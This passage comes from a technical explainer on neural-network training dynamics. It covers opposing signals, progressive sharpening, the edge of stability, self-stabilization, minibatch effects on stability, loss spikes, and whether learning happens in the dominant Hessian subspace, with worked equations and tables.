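With cross-entropy, disagreement also keeps the curvature high, because confident predictions add almost none. If every image with sky showed a plane, the network would become confident and the curvature would vanish. If half show planes and the network has no other information, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5. With two classes and a = 20, each image then has a curvature of 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 and a gradient of size 10 whose direction depends on its label. But under squared error, any large feature adds sharpness, as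 Rosenfeld and Risteski point out.

A network could avoid the conflict by ignoring the sky, but Rosenfeld and Risteski propose that it uses the sky because this helps early in training. An untrained network has no features subtle enough to tell a bird from a plane, but it responds to a large patch of blue. It can lower the loss fastest by using this response to assign each class a probability equal to its frequency among images with sky. Training suppresses variation in the input that is unrelated to the label, but it keeps the sky signal and may amplify it, because sky predicts the label on average. As the signal grows, a small change in how the network uses it has a larger effect on the loss, so the loss becomes sharper in that direction.

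They tested this by passing a plain sky-colored square through the ResNet-18 during training. The network quickly learned to use the color, and the length of its internal representation of the square grew rapidly. Its prediction then swung between "plane" and other classes from step to step, and the representation shrank again over thousands of steps. Squares of other colors and a photograph of grass gave similar results. In a version of VGG-11, the representation shrank much less after its initial growth.

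They also trained this VGG-11 with a learning rate small enough to approximate gradient flow, without oscillation. In that run the representations kept growing, so the growth comes from descending the loss and doesn't depend on large steps.

### Do these examples create the sharp directions?

Let v be the top eigenvector of the full Hessian, with length 1, and Hᵢ the Hessian of the loss on example i alone. The sharpness is then

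λ₁ = vᵀHv = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵀHᵢv

which is the average over all examples of their individual curvature along v. A few examples can supply a large part of it if their values are extreme. Because their groups have much more curvature along v than random examples do, Rosenfeld and Risteski conclude that the outlier directions of the Hessian are precisely the directions of opposing signals.

The measurements support a weaker claim. The method selects examples whose loss changes most in a step, and once training oscillates, the steps are largest along the sharpest directions. The selected examples must therefore be sensitive to those directions, so the selection partly explains their high curvature along v. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the total sharpness the groups contribute. The plots use twenty images per group, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10. To contribute even 1% of the sharpness, those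 images would need 25 times the average curvature along v. The complete groups are no doubt larger, but it is hard to say by how much without a definition of the feature.

Papyan's class-based explanation of the outliers is compatible with this one. Liao and Kyrillidis found that the gradients of different classes nearly cancel, so two classes are themselves a kind of opposing pair. Planes and birds against a blue sky may be examples on which two classes conflict most strongly. Opposing signals can also occur in tasks without classes, such as the polynomial task, so they cover more cases.

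The location of the curvature is consistent with an explanation based on simple features of the input. Rosenfeld and Risteski summed the squared entries of the top eigenvector within each layer. In the ResNet-18, nearly all of the total was in the first convolutional layer after the first few steps, and the same pattern developed more slowly in VGG-11. In the vision transformer, most of it was in the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors. The pattern was weaker in a small language model, where they had to approximate the eigenvector with a running average of squared gradients. These early layers process colors and tokens directly, and a small change in them affects everything downstream.

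### What minibatches change

With minibatches, opposing gradients often don't cancel. In the example with 0.5% of the data in each group, a random batch of 128 contains no planes with sky about 53% of the time, and half of all batches contain images from exactly one of the two groups. Suppose that w = 0 and the only image with sky in a batch is a plane. The gradient is then −20/128, or about −0.16. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step cuts the loss on planes with sky from 0.5 to 0.24 and raises it to 0.86 on the opposing group. This learning rate is well within the stable range for the full dataset, so the swing is due entirely to sampling.

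Rosenfeld and Risteski trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 using SGD with the same batch size and tracked four pairs of groups. The losses of paired groups still clearly swung in opposite directions, but they didn't alternate at every step, and sometimes both groups moved the same way, as one would expect if many batches contain a feature on only one side or not at all. The losses also varied much more than the loss on an equally large random set of images, so the groups' small size doesn't explain the swings. Results were similar with and without batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal signals.

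SGD therefore adds a second source of movement along these directions, on top of the overshooting that also occurs under full-batch gradient descent.

### A model in which sharpening is provable

In the one-weight example, the sensitivity a is fixed, so the curvature never changes. In a real network, the sensitivity to a feature depends on other weights, which also change during training. Rosenfeld and Risteski analyze a two-layer linear network, the simplest case in which this happens.

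Each input has an ordinary part x, with d₁ numbers and the identity matrix as its covariance, and an outlier part x_o, with d₂ numbers, where d₂ is at least d₁. On most inputs x_o is zero. On a small fraction p of them, the entries of x_o are all equal to +√(α/(p·d₂)) or all equal to −√(α/(p·d₂)), with equal probability. The squared length of x_o is then α/p on the outliers and α on average over the whole dataset, so α measures the strength of the signal. The target and the network are

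y = βᵀx + √(α/p) on the outliers, and y = βᵀx elsewhere

f = c(bᵀx + b_oᵀx_o)

where β is a fixed vector, the vectors b and b_o form the first layer, and the number c is the second. Both kinds of outlier need the same positive amount added to the output. But the network is linear, so whatever x_o adds for one sign, it subtracts for the other. Any use of x_o helps half of the outliers and hurts the other half, and the best choice is b_o = 0.

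Only the part of b_o that lies along x_o affects the output, so it is simplest to let b_o point that way. Averaging the squared error then gives

2L = ‖cb − β‖² + α(c²‖b_o‖² + 1)

The constant α is an error on the outliers that no choice of weights can remove. The curvature along b_o is αc², so it depends on the second layer.

Gradient flow on this loss also has a conserved quantity. The gradients imply that c² − ‖b‖² − ‖b_o‖² never changes, and at the starting point Rosenfeld and Risteski assume, it is zero. This is enough to work out what happens when α is large:

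1. The outlier term dominates the loss, and gradient flow lowers it by shrinking both b_o and c. This takes a time of order 1/α, too short for b to change much. By the end, b_o is almost zero and c² has fallen from 1 to about ‖b‖², which is d₁/(d₁ + d₂).
2. The remaining error is the difference between cb and β. The two layers now grow together, with c² ≈ ‖b‖², until cb = β. At that point c² = ‖β‖, so the curvature along b_o is α‖β‖.

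With d₂ = 2d₁ and ‖β‖ = 10, for example, the sharpness starts at about 2.5α, falls to about α/3, and then rises toward 10α. The network has stopped using x_o, but it has become far more sensitive to any accidental use of it, because the second layer amplifies whatever the first layer passes on. This sharpening requires depth, because the Hessian would be constant if c were fixed.

Rosenfeld and Risteski prove bounds on both phases. Let k = d₂/d₁, and suppose ‖β‖ is greater than both 24/5 and d₁/√(d₁ + d₂).

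- **Theorem 3.1 (sharpness first falls).** The initial sharpness lies between α and 3α. If √α is at least some constant times ‖β‖k ln k, then b_o and the sharpness both decrease, roughly as e^(−αt), until a time t₁ of at most ln(‖β‖/2)/(2‖β‖).
- **Theorem 3.2 (sharpness then rises).** If √α is at least some constant times 1 + ‖β‖²k ln k, the sharpness rises after t₁ and reaches at least ⅝‖β‖α.

Since ‖β‖ is above 24/5, the bound in Theorem 3.2 is above 3α, so the sharpness always ends higher than it began. The fall in Theorem 3.1 matches Cohen and colleagues' earlier observation that sharpness in real networks sometimes drops briefly before it rises, particularly with squared error.

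The theorems assume a very strong signal. With ‖β‖ = 10 and d₂ = 2d₁, Theorem 3.2 requires α to be on the order of 10,000, up to an unspecified constant. The curvature along an ordinary direction of b is c², so the outlier direction must be about 10,000 times as sharp as an ordinary one.

The proofs also don't cover oscillation, because they analyze gradient flow, which cannot overshoot. Gradient descent with a learning rate above 16/(5‖β‖α) exceeds the stability limit for a sharpness of ⅝‖β‖α, and b_o should then start to grow again while changing sign at each step. Rosenfeld and Risteski observed this in simulations of the model and saw similar behavior in a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they did not prove it. They also acknowledge that the best predictor in the model ignores x_o, whereas the sky in real images is a partly reliable clue to the label.

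### How strong is the evidence?

The most obvious objection is that people chose the groups by eye. Rosenfeld and Risteski answer that this isn't cherry-picking, because the signals obey the maxim "I know it when I see it". Their unsorted images make this convincing for plain colors and less so for the vision transformer. Even for colors, a person can't tell from a picture of a blue sky whether the network is responding to the blue or to something that goes with it, such as the lack of texture. The colored squares help because they contain nothing but color. There is no equally clean test for a feature like wheels. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that a program could do the grouping instead, by clustering examples whose losses move together or whose gradients point the same way.

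Without a formal definition of opposing signals, no one can measure what share of a dataset consists of them or show that a given network has none.

Most of the evidence comes from small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, usually with full-batch gradient descent. The language experiments used GPT-2 and a subset of web text, both small by current standards. Language has very many features on which examples could disagree, and it is unclear whether a few opposing pairs would stand out in a large model as they do in CIFAR-10.

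Rosenfeld and Risteski saw that swings in the loss on their groups coincide with spikes in the overall loss, and they conjecture that opposing signals cause the edge of stability. The same pattern could arise if the sharpest direction became unstable for some other reason and the examples most sensitive to it showed the largest swings. On their poster, they describe their account as their "current (incomplete) understanding". Testing the conjecture would require changing the examples and seeing whether the sharp direction changes with them.

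*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* describes an experiment in which a small fully connected network learned to separate cars from trucks using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Before training, the researchers altered 50 of the images, pushing each car away from the average truck and each truck away from the average car. By the time the sharpness reached the stability limit, the gradient of these 50 images, 0.5% of the data, lay almost entirely along the top eigenvector.

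They then moved the same 50 images equally far, but each in its own random direction. The alignment collapsed, and the group's squared gradient along the top eigenvector fell by about a factor of ten. A group therefore dominates the sharpest direction only if its members are unusual in the same way. The size of the effect is plausible, because k equal pulls in one direction add up to k, while k equal pulls in random directions add up to only about √k. For 50 images, these totals are 50 and about 7.

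The experiment confirms that a small group with a strong shared feature can determine the sharpest direction, but it doesn't test whether the group has to contain a conflict. Pushing the cars one way and the trucks the other makes them easier to tell apart, so a single change in the weights can help both. This agrees with the algebra, in which the curvature depends on the squares of the sensitivities, so their signs don't matter.

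Conflict mattered once cross-entropy replaced squared error. The shifted images' gradients still pointed along the top eigenvector, but they became tiny because the network soon classified those images confidently. The strongest pull along that eigenvector now came from 50 other images, which looked ordinary but had deliberately wrong labels. Each resembles many images with the opposite label, so the network can fit it only by memorizing it or by doing worse on the similar images. This supports the idea that large gradients last where similar examples disagree, although the disagreement here came from wrong labels, and most of Rosenfeld and Risteski's examples were labeled correctly.

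In unaltered images, the link between being unusual and having a gradient along the sharpest direction was weaker. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its gradient's alignment with the top eigenvector was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising, 0.39 at the edge of stability, and negative later in training. Pixel distance from the class average is a crude measure of whether an image shares a strong feature with other images, so a modest correlation is not surprising.

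The shifted images also had the strongest pull along the top eigenvector under SGD with batches of 128. In a small residual network, however, the mislabeled images had the strongest pull even with squared error, which fits Rosenfeld and Risteski's view that what counts as an outlier depends on the architecture. The pattern also became less clear as the number of classes grew. With ten classes of small ImageNet photographs, the mislabeled images accounted for about 25% of the gradient norm but only 3% of the alignment with the top eigenvector. There were now several sharp directions, and studying any one of them would miss most of these images' contribution.

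## How do outliers make training oscillate and spike?

A sharp direction doesn't destabilize training as long as the sharpness stays below the stability limit, 2/η. In most neural networks, though, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit, and the weights then start to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction.

### One cycle at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and co-authors with the conjecture, based on experiments with SGD, that sharpness tends to rise until instability stops it. In 2021 they tested it without minibatch noise. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness along the way. The same sequence appeared in every architecture they tried:

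1. The sharpness rises, apart from a brief dip at the start, while the loss falls at every step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. The sharpness reaches the stability limit, which was 200 in the run with η = 0.01.
3. The weights begin to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and each swing is larger than the last. At first the swings are too small to affect the loss, which keeps falling.
4. The swings become large enough to raise the loss. In the run with η = 0.01, this loss spike came about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the limit.
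5. The loss comes down again, and the run settles into the edge of stability.

Their later paper on central flows shows the last stage in more detail. In a small vision transformer, the sharpness dropped rapidly after the loss began to rise. Once the sharpness was below the limit, the swings shrank and it started to climb again.

Cohen and colleagues also showed that the sharpness would keep rising if the learning rate didn't limit it. They trained a network with η = 2/200 and cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise from 200 and stopped at the new limit of 300. In a VGG network trained with steps too small to overshoot, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to keep the sharpness under the limit throughout that path. Training at such small learning rates is slow. In one of their experiments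 with cross-entropy, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate where the sharpness never reached the limit, and 1,000 steps at a larger one where it did.

### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

In a quadratic approximation of the loss, the curvature is constant, so an unstable run has no way to recover. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the recovery with the next term of the expansion. Let w̄ be the point around which the weights oscillate, u the top eigenvector, S the sharpness and x the displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is

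∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second changes sign with x and produces the back-and-forth motion. The third points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. It contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and every gradient descent step moves the weights toward lower sharpness.

The third term arises because weights at a distance x up the valley wall have an extra loss of ½Sx². Moving along the valley to where the walls are less steep reduces this loss, so the gradient descent step has a component in that direction.

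Two weights are enough to reproduce the whole cycle. Take the loss

L(x, s) = ½sx² − αs

where s is the curvature along x, and −αs stands in for the rest of the loss, which falls as s grows. Gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηsₜ)xₜ

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η(α − ½xₜ²)

While x is small, s rises by about ηα per step. When s passes 2/η, x grows and changes sign at every step. When ½x² exceeds α, s falls. Once s is back below 2/η, x shrinks and s can rise again.

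For a general loss, Damian and colleagues derive almost the same equations. With y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

where α = −∇L·∇S measures how fast descending the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. The two effects balance when the size of the oscillation is δ = √(2α/β).

The oscillation usually overshoots this balance. In a continuous version of the equations, x and y move around a closed loop, along which the quantity

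h(x²/δ²) + y²/α, where h(z) = z − ln z − 1

stays constant. This lets us calculate the size of the spike. If x is δ/100 when the sharpness crosses the limit, it peaks at about 3.4δ. If x is only δ/10,000, it peaks at about 4.6δ. The extra loss is proportional to x², so it reaches about 12 times its balanced value in the first case and 21 times in the second. A smaller initial oscillation gives a larger spike because the sharpness has longer to climb before the oscillation can push it down.

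Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, saw something similar in a very small network. The sharpness at which the sudden drop began depended on numerical precision, and at high precision the loss could blow up. This makes sense if rounding errors start the oscillation.

The continuous equations predict cycles that repeat forever at the same size. In practical networks, the cycles often shrink over time, and Yoo and colleagues say the reason is not well understood.

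Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimizes the loss subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable and that progressive sharpening occurs (α > 0). *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) proves both progressive sharpening and self-stabilization, but only for a toy model.

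### Following the average path

More than one eigenvalue usually reaches the limit. In the vision transformer, one reached it at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. With k unstable directions, the number of interacting quantities grows as k², and the motion is often chaotic. In the central-flows paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore model only the smoothed path instead of the individual swings.

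Averaged over many swings, x is zero but x² is not. If σ² is the average of x², the smoothed path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The sharpness along this path then changes at the rate ηα − ½ησ²β. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays at 2/η, so this rate must be zero, which gives σ² = 2α/β. This is the square of Damian and colleagues' balance point δ. Substituting this value into the equation removes only the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the stable region.

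Although the derivation is informal, the formula matched the measured size of the oscillations in the vision transformer, and the flow stayed close to the weights that gradient descent reached. Gradient flow, which ignores the oscillations, drifted away from those weights.

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it can't reproduce the overshoot when a run first reaches the limit. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, lets the oscillation evolve by its own equation. The model has a center w̄, a direction u and a size x:

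dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)]

du/dt = 2[H − (uᵀHu)I]u

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The center of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends. Its direction turns toward the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and its size grows when the sharpness is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. The size responds to changes in sharpness with a delay, which causes the overshoot. In a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow tracked gradient descent about equally well over the whole run, but only Edge Flow reproduced the sharpness oscillating around the limit at the start.

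Marion then tried two ways of removing the first loss spike in a three-layer network trained on 400 images. Dividing each step of the center's movement into eight smaller ones suppressed the spike without affecting self-stabilization. Starting with a larger oscillation also made the spike smaller, as the closed loops predict. Marion interprets the spike as an artifact of finite steps, because a full-size step can't follow the sharp turn that the ½x²∇S term causes once the oscillation is large. This suggests that self-stabilization doesn't require a loss spike, although Marion tested this only on that small network, with full-batch gradient descent.

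Gradient descent can also end up in regions that are too flat. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) chose each step size by a search that allows temporary rises in the loss, which put training at the edge of stability from the start. They prove that with squared error and K classes, the sharpness can't fall below 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes. Some runs reached this floor early and stayed there for many steps while the training loss hardly fell. These runs succeeded when the step size η was kept below K, which keeps the stability limit 2/η above the floor.

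### Why does the sharpness rise in the first place?

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η, but the rise that comes before it needs a separate explanation. Three have some support.

Yoo and colleagues study a linear network with a single unit in each layer, f(x) = (x·u)v₁v₂…v_D₋₁, where u is a vector, the v's are numbers, and D is the depth. In this model, as in practical networks, sharpening is stronger with more data, more layers and larger batches. They summarize the dataset by a number they call its difficulty:

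Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the strength of the i-th main direction of variation in the inputs, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that varies along it. Fitting labels that depend on weak directions requires large weights, so those directions add a lot to Q. For a plain linear model, √Q is the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

With two layers, the product of u and v has to reach this length. If the layers start out balanced, they grow together, and v² ends at √Q. The curvature along the strongest input direction is then about σ₁²√Q/N for N examples. For depth D the formula becomes

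S ≈ σ₁² Q^((D−1)/D) / N

Yoo and colleagues computed these quantities for random sets of cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

Extra layers raise the predicted sharpness only when Q is above 1. The prediction also correlated with the measured final sharpness in wider networks, at 0.99 for a five-layer linear network and 0.81 for a four-layer nonlinear one, although the absolute values didn't match.

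Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute progressive sharpening to opposing signals. Yoo and colleagues object that this account doesn't predict how much sharpening to expect or relate it to measurable properties of the data. But in the two-layer models behind both accounts, the second layer has to grow to fit the labels, which makes the loss sharper along the strongest input direction. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's model, that direction is the outlier feature. Opposing signals can therefore explain which direction becomes sharp, and dataset difficulty predicts how sharp it gets.

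*Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (Lowell and Kastner, 2024) offers an explanation that is harder to reconcile with these. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. Suppose that each of two layers multiplies a signal by 3 along one direction and by 0.3 along the perpendicular one. If the strong direction of the first layer feeds into the strong direction of the second, a signal can grow by a factor of 9. If it feeds into the weak direction, the signal is multiplied by at most 0.9. Curvature depends on the square of this factor, so rotating one layer can change the sharpness a hundredfold without making either layer stronger.

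Lowell and Kastner trained 368 six-layer networks on images, heart recordings, text and synthetic data. Their training method avoids overshooting along the sharpest directions, so the sharpness could rise freely, and it grew by a factor of up to 5.45. They then split the first layer's contribution to the sharpness, which usually dominates, into five factors. The alignment between layers grew by a factor of up to 29 and the combined strength of the individual layers by up to 3.9, while the other three factors at most roughly doubled. The peak alignment also grew as a power of the dataset size. For CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy the exponent was 0.49, so doubling the data raised the peak by about 40%.

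This effect can't occur in the one-unit model because its later layers are single numbers, which are always perfectly aligned, so the sharpness can rise only if the weights grow. A wide network starts with random, poorly aligned layers, and training can produce much of the required amplification by rotating them. That may be why a formula based on growing weights still ranks wide networks well by their final sharpness.

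Lowell and Kastner's evidence doesn't establish their claim that alignment causes the edge of stability. They estimate that if alignment had not increased, all their cross-entropy runs would have been stable at learning rates below 0.0006. At those rates the stability limit is more than 3,000, so the estimate doesn't show that the networks would have stayed stable at an ordinary learning rate such as 0.01. They also tested only fully connected networks, and their measurements show that the layers align but not why. In the central-flows paper, Cohen and colleagues still describe progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained.

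### How minibatches lower the limit

The stability of SGD depends on the curvature of the minibatch losses, which Andreyev and Beneventano measure with a quantity they call Batch Sharpness:

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random minibatch B, and E is the average over minibatches. This quantity is the average curvature along SGD's steps, with more weight on larger steps.

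Outlier examples can make this much larger than the full-batch sharpness. In the earlier one-weight model of images with sky, 1% of the images had gradients of ±20 and a curvature of 400, and the rest had no gradient and a curvature of 1. The full-batch sharpness was 4.99. For random batches of b images, Batch Sharpness works out to 4.99 + 395/b:

| Batch size | Batch Sharpness | Learning rate at which it equals 2/η |
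|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 29.7 | 0.067 |
| 128 | 8.1 | 0.25 |
| Very large | 4.99 | 0.40 |

Batches with an image of sky have larger gradients and higher curvature, so SGD takes its longest steps on the batches where it is most likely to overshoot. As batch size grows, every batch contains about the same share of sky images, and the effect disappears.

The curvature is constant in this model, but it changes during training in a real network. Andreyev and Beneventano found that Batch Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays near it for every batch size they tried. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. The full-batch sharpness is smaller than Batch Sharpness, so it settles below 2/η.

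Gradient noise makes SGD oscillate even when Batch Sharpness is below the limit of 2/η. To distinguish these oscillations from overshooting, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or cut the batch size partway through training. If Batch Sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, the oscillations grew and then settled down. If it had, the change caused a catapult, in which the weights overshoot violently, the loss jumps, and training continues in a flatter region. Catapults also occurred without such a change when SGD happened to draw several unusually sharp batches in a row. Batch Sharpness then shot up, fell quickly and began to climb again.

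In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) find that the limit for small batches depends instead on the trace of the neural tangent kernel, a table of the dot products between the examples' sensitivities to the weights. The trace is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, including the bulk as well as the outliers. In the earlier example of 1,000 examples with a shared direction, the Gauss-Newton matrix had one eigenvalue of 1.009 and 999 of 0.009, for a sum of 10. The outlier determines the sharpness but is only a tenth of this sum. Batch Sharpness agrees with the sum when each batch is a single example, because each step then has a curvature of 10 along its own gradient.

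Agarwala and Pennington also call the slower rise of the large eigenvalues under SGD conservative sharpening, and they study the slowdown in a simplified model. Yoo and colleagues find a possible mechanism in their two-layer network, where the sharpness is lower when the first layer has the larger share of the total weight. Each SGD step tends to shift weight toward the first layer, and the part of this shift due to minibatch noise is proportional to η² and roughly to 1/b. Small batches and large learning rates therefore limit the sharpening even before training reaches the edge.

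### The largest example sets the spike threshold

Stability on average still leaves room for occasional spikes. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate how likely they are in a two-layer linear network with n hidden units. Each input is a single number s, the correct output is always 0, and SGD uses one example per step. Let μ be the network's output for s = 1, and let λ be the average over the hidden units of their squared input weight plus their squared output weight. The curvature of the loss on input s is then about λs². While μ is small compared with √(n/η), a step on input s gives

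μₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηλs²)μₜ

This is the same factor as for gradient descent on a parabola, except that it changes with the example. The step enlarges μ when λ is above 2/(ηs²). The largest input has the lowest threshold, so it alone sets the value of λ above which a spike is possible, however rarely SGD draws it. Full-batch gradient descent has a higher threshold because it uses the average of s² over the data.

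Over many steps, these factors multiply. Whether μ typically grows or shrinks therefore depends on the average logarithm of the factor:

G = Σᵢ pᵢ ln|1 − ηλsᵢ²|

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing input i. If G is positive, μ almost certainly grows until the loss spikes. If G is negative, μ usually shrinks, and a spike takes an unlucky series of large inputs. The probability that μ grows M-fold is then of order M^(−ϑ), where ϑ is the positive solution of

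Σᵢ pᵢ|1 − ηλsᵢ²|^ϑ = 1

Suppose 90% of the inputs have size 1, 10% have size 2, and ηλ = 0.8. Spikes are possible because ηλ exceeds 2/4 = 0.5, the threshold for the larger inputs. The average of s² is 1.3, so full-batch descent multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8 × 1.3 = −0.04 at each step. It is stable and removes almost all of the error in a single step.

Under SGD, an input of size 1 multiplies μ by 0.2, and an input of size 2 multiplies it by −2.2. The average logarithm G is 0.9 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 2.2 ≈ −1.37, so μ typically shrinks to about a quarter of its size at each step. The exponent ϑ is about 2.9, since 0.9 × 0.2^2.91 + 0.1 × 2.2^2.91 ≈ 0.008 + 0.992 = 1. The probability that μ grows tenfold, and the loss a hundredfold, is therefore about 10^(−2.9), or a little over one in a thousand. A direct count gives nearly the same answer, since three inputs of size 2 in a row multiply the size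 of μ by 10.6 and occur with probability 0.001.

The average loss is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 2.2² = 0.52 at each step, so it roughly halves each time even though individual runs sometimes spike. Gess and Heydecker point out that the average loss starts to grow only when ϑ falls below 2.

Their own examples show that a spike under full-batch descent and a spike under SGD don't imply each other. In this table, the first row is the case just worked out, and the factors are absolute values:

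| Input sizes (share) | ηλ | SGD factors | Full-batch factor | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (90%), 2 (10%) | 0.8 | 0.2, 2.2 | 0.04 | −1.37 | Full-batch stable, SGD spikes rare |
| 1 (60%), 3 (40%) | 0.4 | 0.6, 2.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 | Full-batch stable, SGD spike almost certain |
| 3.74 (60%), 5.92 (40%) | 0.1 | 0.4, 2.5 | 1.24 | −0.18 | Full-batch spikes, SGD spike not guaranteed |

A large enough spike also lowers the curvature λ. Each step reduces λ by an amount proportional to ημ²/n, which is negligible until μ approaches √(n/η). Gess and Heydecker prove that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, λ can fall substantially only through these large spikes. The effect resembles self-stabilization, but its timing is random.

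The probability of a spike that large is of order (n/η)^(−ϑ/2). For n/η = 10¹² and the exponent in our example, it is below 10⁻¹⁷, so such a spike would never happen in practice. For another of the paper's datasets, ϑ is only 0.10 at ηλ = 3.14, and the probability is about 0.25. In that dataset ϑ is larger at both ηλ = 2.60 and ηλ = 3.95, so more curvature doesn't always make spikes more likely. Repeating examples does make them more likely, because training on each example k times in a row divides ϑ by k. In our example, k = 2 would raise the chance of tenfold growth from about 0.001 to about 0.035.

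All the inputs in this model have the same correct output, so large examples cause spikes without opposing signals. This agreement also makes later spikes less likely, because the gradients shrink along with μ, so a spike of a given height takes a longer series of large inputs. If examples conflicted, minibatch steps would keep pushing μ away from zero, which should give spikes new chances to start.

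### Loss spikes in large language model runs

Large training runs also have loss spikes, but it is harder to tell whether outliers cause them. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute loss spikes and interruptions in GPT-3's training to its learning-rate schedule. They also mention occasional sharp surges in the loss of Meta's language model LLaMA, but don't name a cause. Both accounts briefly summarize other groups' reports and include no measurements of curvature.

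A learning-rate schedule can cause a spike without any change in the data. Doubling the learning rate η halves the stability limit, so a run that was stable can suddenly be well above it. The weights overshoot along sharp directions first, but the schedule triggers the spike. The effect also depends on the algorithm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, a single jump in the learning rate caused PPO to collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3 stayed stable.

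Faults in the computation can raise the loss even where it is nearly flat. For example, a step along a gradient with the wrong sign raises the loss at any sharpness. Zhang and colleagues injected several disturbances into training and scored the intensity of each resulting spike. A jump in the learning rate scored 5.0, random noise added to the weights scored 7.0, and a flipped gradient scored 219.3. Training recovered from the first two without delay but took 113 steps to recover from the flipped gradient.

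Bad batches are harder to distinguish from outliers because the same batch can be harmless at one point in training and harmful at another. In Gess and Heydecker's model, an input of size 2 multiplies the error by 0.6 when ηλ is 0.4 and by 2.2 when ηλ is 0.8. In the second case, removing the batch would prevent the spike, but so would lowering the learning rate or being in a flatter region. Andreyev and Beneventano observed catapults after several sharp batches, which suggests that this happens in real networks, but their networks were image classifiers trained on at most 32,000 images.

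A spike alone gives little indication of its cause. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the gradients of different minibatches abruptly stopped pointing in similar directions after every kind of disturbance, at every model size. To show that outliers caused a particular spike, one would need to know the sharpness and the loss on each example just before it, and then restart training from that point, first with a different batch and then with the same batch and a smaller learning rate.

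## Does learning happen in the outlier directions?

The sharp directions limit the learning rate and produce much of the oscillation in training. In 2018 they also seemed to be where training makes its progress. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer measured how much of the full-batch gradient g lies in the dominant subspace, using the fraction

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

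where g_top is the projection of g onto the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian and k is the number of classes. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. In all three, f_top started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. Ten directions then held almost the whole gradient.

Finding the top eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of cases they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, which takes a single Hessian-vector product. Multiplying by H stretches a vector along the sharp directions and shrinks it almost to zero along the flat ones. The cosine is therefore close to zero for a random vector in the full space, but they estimated it at about 0.87 for a random vector inside the dominant subspace. The measured averages ranged from 0.86, for networks trained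 on random labels, to 0.99, for a network fitted to a noisy sine curve. A network trained with Adam averaged 0.89.

To first order, a gradient descent step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². A step along g_top alone lowers it by η‖g_top‖², which is nearly as much when f_top is close to 1. The dominant subspace also changes slowly after roughly the first hundred steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly inside it. This is true in their model of a linear classifier for two classes, each consisting of a single point. The curvature in that model is exactly zero outside the span of the top two eigenvectors, and the gradient always stays within that span. In real networks, a small part of the gradient lies outside the dominant subspace, and the argument depends on that part being unimportant.

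### Training inside and outside the dominant subspace

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the argument directly. They trained networks with ordinary SGD until the gradient aligned with the dominant subspace, and then continued with one of two modified algorithms:

- **Dom-SGD:** wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηPgₜ
- **Bulk-SGD:** wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(I − P)gₜ

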